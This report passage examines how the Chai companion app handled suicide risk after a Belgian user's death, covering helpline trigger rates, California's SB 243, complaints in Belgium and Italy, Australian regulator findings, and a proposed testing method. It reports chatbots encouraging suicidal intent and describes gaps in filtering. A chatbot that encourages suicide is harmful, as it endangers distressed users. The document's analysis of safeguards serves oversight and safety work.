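Insider saw a warning about one time in three. If that was the true trigger rate, and each message had the same independent chance of triggering the warning, a user who sent nine messages about suicide would have a (2/3)⁹, or about 3%, chance of seeing no warning. Chai could then correctly say that 97% of such users would see a helpline at least once, and a critic could correctly reply that, on average, six of the nine answers would have no helpline under them.

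The critic's figure is more reliable, though, because it holds even if the detector didn't miss messages at random, and it probably didn't. If it caught every message from a third of users and none from the rest, only 33% of users would ever see a helpline.

Which figure matters more depends on what the warning is for. One warning in nine messages might be enough for people to learn that help exists, since they can write down a phone number after seeing it once, but it is not enough to counter a harmful answer six messages later. A user like Pierre, who had confided in Eliza for six weeks, may well have given more weight to what Eliza wrote than to a standard notice beneath it.

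Stopping the conversation has its own risk. De Ketelaere had said that Pierre's chat should have stopped or warned him, as if either would be enough. But a person who finally tells someone about wanting to die and gets silence or a curt notice may feel rejected and learn to avoid the words that caused it, leaving a detector with even fewer signs to detect. A warm reply that declines to discuss methods and urges the person to contact someone seems better than either silence or Chai's original arrangement.

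Specialists had not settled the matter by 2026. According to Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, the nonprofit brought together AI companies, clinicians and people with lived experience that March to "start addressing" how chatbots should respond.

### What California's law asks for

California, where Chai has its headquarters, has passed a law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), that covers anyone who offers companion chatbots to users in the state. Operators must not let a chatbot talk to users unless they have a protocol for "preventing the production" of content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and operators must publish the protocol's details online.

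So the law requires both prevention and referral. The words "including, but not limited to" make the notice one required part of the protocol, so on a plain reading a company that only showed helplines would fall short. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* summarized an earlier, weaker draft as requiring operators to have a protocol for "addressing" what a user expressed to the chatbot. Chai's 2023 warning might have satisfied that requirement.

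The enforcement provisions are less demanding than the duty. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis notices they issued and describe their protocols, but they need not report how often their bots encouraged suicide. A count of 10,000 notices could mean that a company's detector worked well or that its bots kept drawing people into the subject. Lawmakers had considered a better version. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* says it would have required operators to count suicidal ideation "whether expressed by the user or prompted by the chatbot" and submit to regular outside audits. The enacted text has neither requirement, though it does let people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

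The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026), signed on 10 September 2026, amends the same part of the code and adds protections for children. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must also either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Pierre was in his thirties, so an alert to parents would not have helped him.

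Chai now describes a safeguard much closer to the 2025 law than to its first warning. The *Safety Center* page on Chai's website sets out a protocol "to prevent the production of self-harm content", which is nearly the statute's wording. Chai says it scans every user message as it arrives. If it detects self-harm, the system either doesn't respond or substitutes a safer response, and a user who expresses an intent to self-harm gets a notice about crisis services. The page is undated, but it mentions paid access in some regions, so it probably describes the app in 2026.

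As written, this fixes the main fault Vice found in 2023. But the protocol starts from the user's message and mentions no check on the bot's reply, so it would do little to protect someone who hinted at suicide in words the scanner did not recognize.

### Complaints in Belgium and a test in Italy

Critics complained to the authorities within weeks of La Libre's report. The Safe AI Companion Collective, which included Dewitte and De Ketelaere, addressed *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (2023), dated 15 April, to Belgium's data protection authority. It sent a separate complaint to the economy ministry on 3 June, and the press reported both in August.

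Dewitte explained that the group picked Chai because the company shifted part of the safety work onto independent developers and rewarded them for engagement. Both complaints argued that Chai had no process for finding and reducing risks before they hurt someone. The group wanted regulators to make such a process a condition of offering the app, and neither a warning nor a refusal would meet that condition. *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* asked the ministry to open an investigation and consider measures against the product.

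The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Belgian authorities had begun an investigation that July, after a complaint from Dewitte. No outcome is publicly known, so the investigation shows that officials took the complaint seriously but does not establish how the bots behaved.

In a September 2024 article for the magazine L'Espresso, Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, described creating a companion on Chai and telling it that he was tired of living. By his account, the companion encouraged suicidal intent. Scorza asked whether Italy should make such services inaccessible.

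His test has the same weaknesses as the reporters' tests in 2023. It was a single account of a persona he had made himself. But it took place about seventeen months after Chai introduced the warning, too late to blame an unfinished release. A real person might also say "tired of living", and a detector that looked for the word "suicide" would miss it.

Italy's privacy authority has since fined the company behind Character.AI, a competitor of Chai, €158,000, partly for inadequate safeguards for minors, according to the OECD's *Italian Privacy Authority Fines Character.AI for Data Protection and Child Safety Failures* (2026). The authority has announced no similar penalty against Chai.

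### What Chai told the Australian regulator

The most detailed account of Chai's later safeguards comes from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. On 16 October 2025 it sent legal notices to Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi, asking how they had protected children between 1 July and 30 September. It published a summary of the answers, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, on 23 March 2026.

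The most important finding here is that Chai did not direct users to support or help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Neither did Chub AI or Nomi, while Character.AI did. Two and a half years earlier, Beauchamp had told Vice that Chai's app would show a helpful text to anyone who raised the subject.

Chai also had few people working on the problem. It reported 6.5 trust and safety staff, including contractors and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it. Character.AI reported 37, and Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated staff. By early 2025 Chai had more than 1.4 million daily users, according to Latent Space, which works out to about one safety worker per 215,000 users.

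The regulator asked each company which of its models had tools to catch self-harm, child sexual abuse material and pornography. It published Chai's answers as shares of the models Chai used.

| What Chai checked | Tools in place | No tools | Hosted by a partner | Outside the question's scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 33% | 22% | 11% | 33% |
| The models' outputs | 22% | 11% | – | 67% |

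These figures are all close to multiples of one ninth, so Chai probably used nine models. If so, it checked prompts on three of the six relevant models and left two unchecked, while an outside partner hosted the sixth. But three of those six would be audio models, because the regulator counted audio models as relevant to prompts and not to outputs. The two unchecked models may therefore have only turned text into speech, which would make the gap much less serious than "22% of models" suggests.

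The gap in output checking is harder to explain away. On the same assumption, only three models produced text, images or video, and the one that the partner hosted had no output check. Chai said the partner's input checks blocked harmful outputs "at the infrastructure level". But an input filter cannot catch a dangerous answer to a harmless-looking message. The regulator did not publish how many conversations that model handled, so the gap could have affected a few of Chai's users or most of them.

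Chai said it relied on a reward model to prevent harmful outputs from the models it hosted itself. If the reward model only ranked candidate replies, as in 2023, it would not block anything, because the app would still send the highest-ranked reply even when all the candidates were bad. A reward model can block replies if the app rejects those below a minimum score, but eSafety does not report whether Chai set one.

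Chai said it deliberately avoided sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a text is positive or negative, because it was "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". That is a fair point, since a user writing a sad story is not necessarily in crisis. Chai instead used intent classification, which estimates what the user wants from the conversation. It said it red-teamed each model before release and regularly afterward, with testers attacking the model to find faults. When testers found failures, Chai retrained its classifiers, and it was "rolling out a user message refusal and redirection system" focused on self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

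Chai also said that when its classifiers flagged an intent to self-harm, a separate model answered the user and provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". This conflicts with the finding that Chai did not direct users to help. The regulator printed both statements without reconciling them.

One possible explanation is that Chai described a system that few users had in September 2025, since eSafety lists real-time redirection of certain prompts among the changes that the company made or planned after receiving the notice. Another is that the separate model did little to help. Elsewhere in its answers, Chai said this model was trained to tell users that their message was inappropriate. A suicidal person who got that reply would not have received harmful instructions, but would have been rebuffed.

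Neither explanation accounts for the warning of March 2023. If the warning had still been running, it would have been Chai's easiest answer when a regulator asked what happened after the company detected self-harm. The warning had most likely disappeared or shrunk to almost nothing by mid-2025, perhaps when Chai replaced its models or rebuilt the app. This is an inference from a summary of the company's answers, and Chai's logs could prove it wrong.

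The regulator ran no technical tests, so it could not confirm the failings or improvements the companies described. Companies have less reason to invent failings than improvements, so the admission about the missing referral is more credible than the claim of "de-escalation". Chai's other figures are of little use. It rated its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low. It confirmed 28 user reports about self-harm in the three months, compared with 642 at Character.AI, but people are unlikely to report a bot that has gently encouraged them to die.

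The inquiry was also about children, but Pierre was an adult. In the regulator's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 1% had used Chai. Most of the findings still apply to adults, because the data was global and Chai had no robust way to tell adults from children.

Since then, Chai has stopped offering free chats in Australia. A paywall may keep out some children, but it does not change what a bot writes to a paying user. According to eSafety, codes that took effect on 9 March 2026 require companion chatbots to provide "appropriate crisis and mental health information", and a company that breaches a direction to comply faces penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In May, the regulator used the codes against a service that makes fake nude images (eSafety, 2026), but it has announced no action against Chai. Digital Policy Alert's *Australia* (2026) called the March findings interim and expected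 a full report in May, but it seems to have misread a footnote about the survey of children.

### Tests that would settle the disputes

Both disputes have lasted partly because nobody has published a proper measurement. To make one, a tester would write a fixed set of messages, ranging from plain statements to hints, and send each one many times to a large sample of personas, both before and after a change to the safeguards. Clinicians would grade the replies without knowing which version of the app produced them. The tester would then publish the trigger rate and the share of harmful replies for each version.

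Publishing the trigger rate and the harmful-reply rate separately matters because one can change without the other. If Chai's 2023 change had raised the trigger rate from zero to 33% and left the harmful-reply rate at 5%, anyone could have seen from the two figures that the company had added a warning but the bots were as dangerous as before.

The samples would have to be much larger than a reporter's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful replies from 5% to 2.5%, a tester would need about 900 replies from each version, and more if replies from the same persona resemble one another. Even if none of 300 replies were harmful, the true rate could still be 1%. The test messages should reflect how distressed people write, which Chai could learn from its logs, and some should stay secret so that the company cannot tune its filters to them.

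These numbers would not show whether a warning leads anyone to seek help. Chai could find out by giving every user in apparent crisis a safe reply and a helpline link, randomly varying the wording, and counting how many open the link. That would also show whether a blunt refusal drives people away. Chai should not randomly assign anyone to receive harmful replies, so there will probably never be a clean test of whether a warning beneath such a reply helps.

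To find out whether a repair lasts, someone has to resend the same messages whenever Chai changes its models. A regulator that can compel answers could demand the results, or open accounts and send the messages itself.
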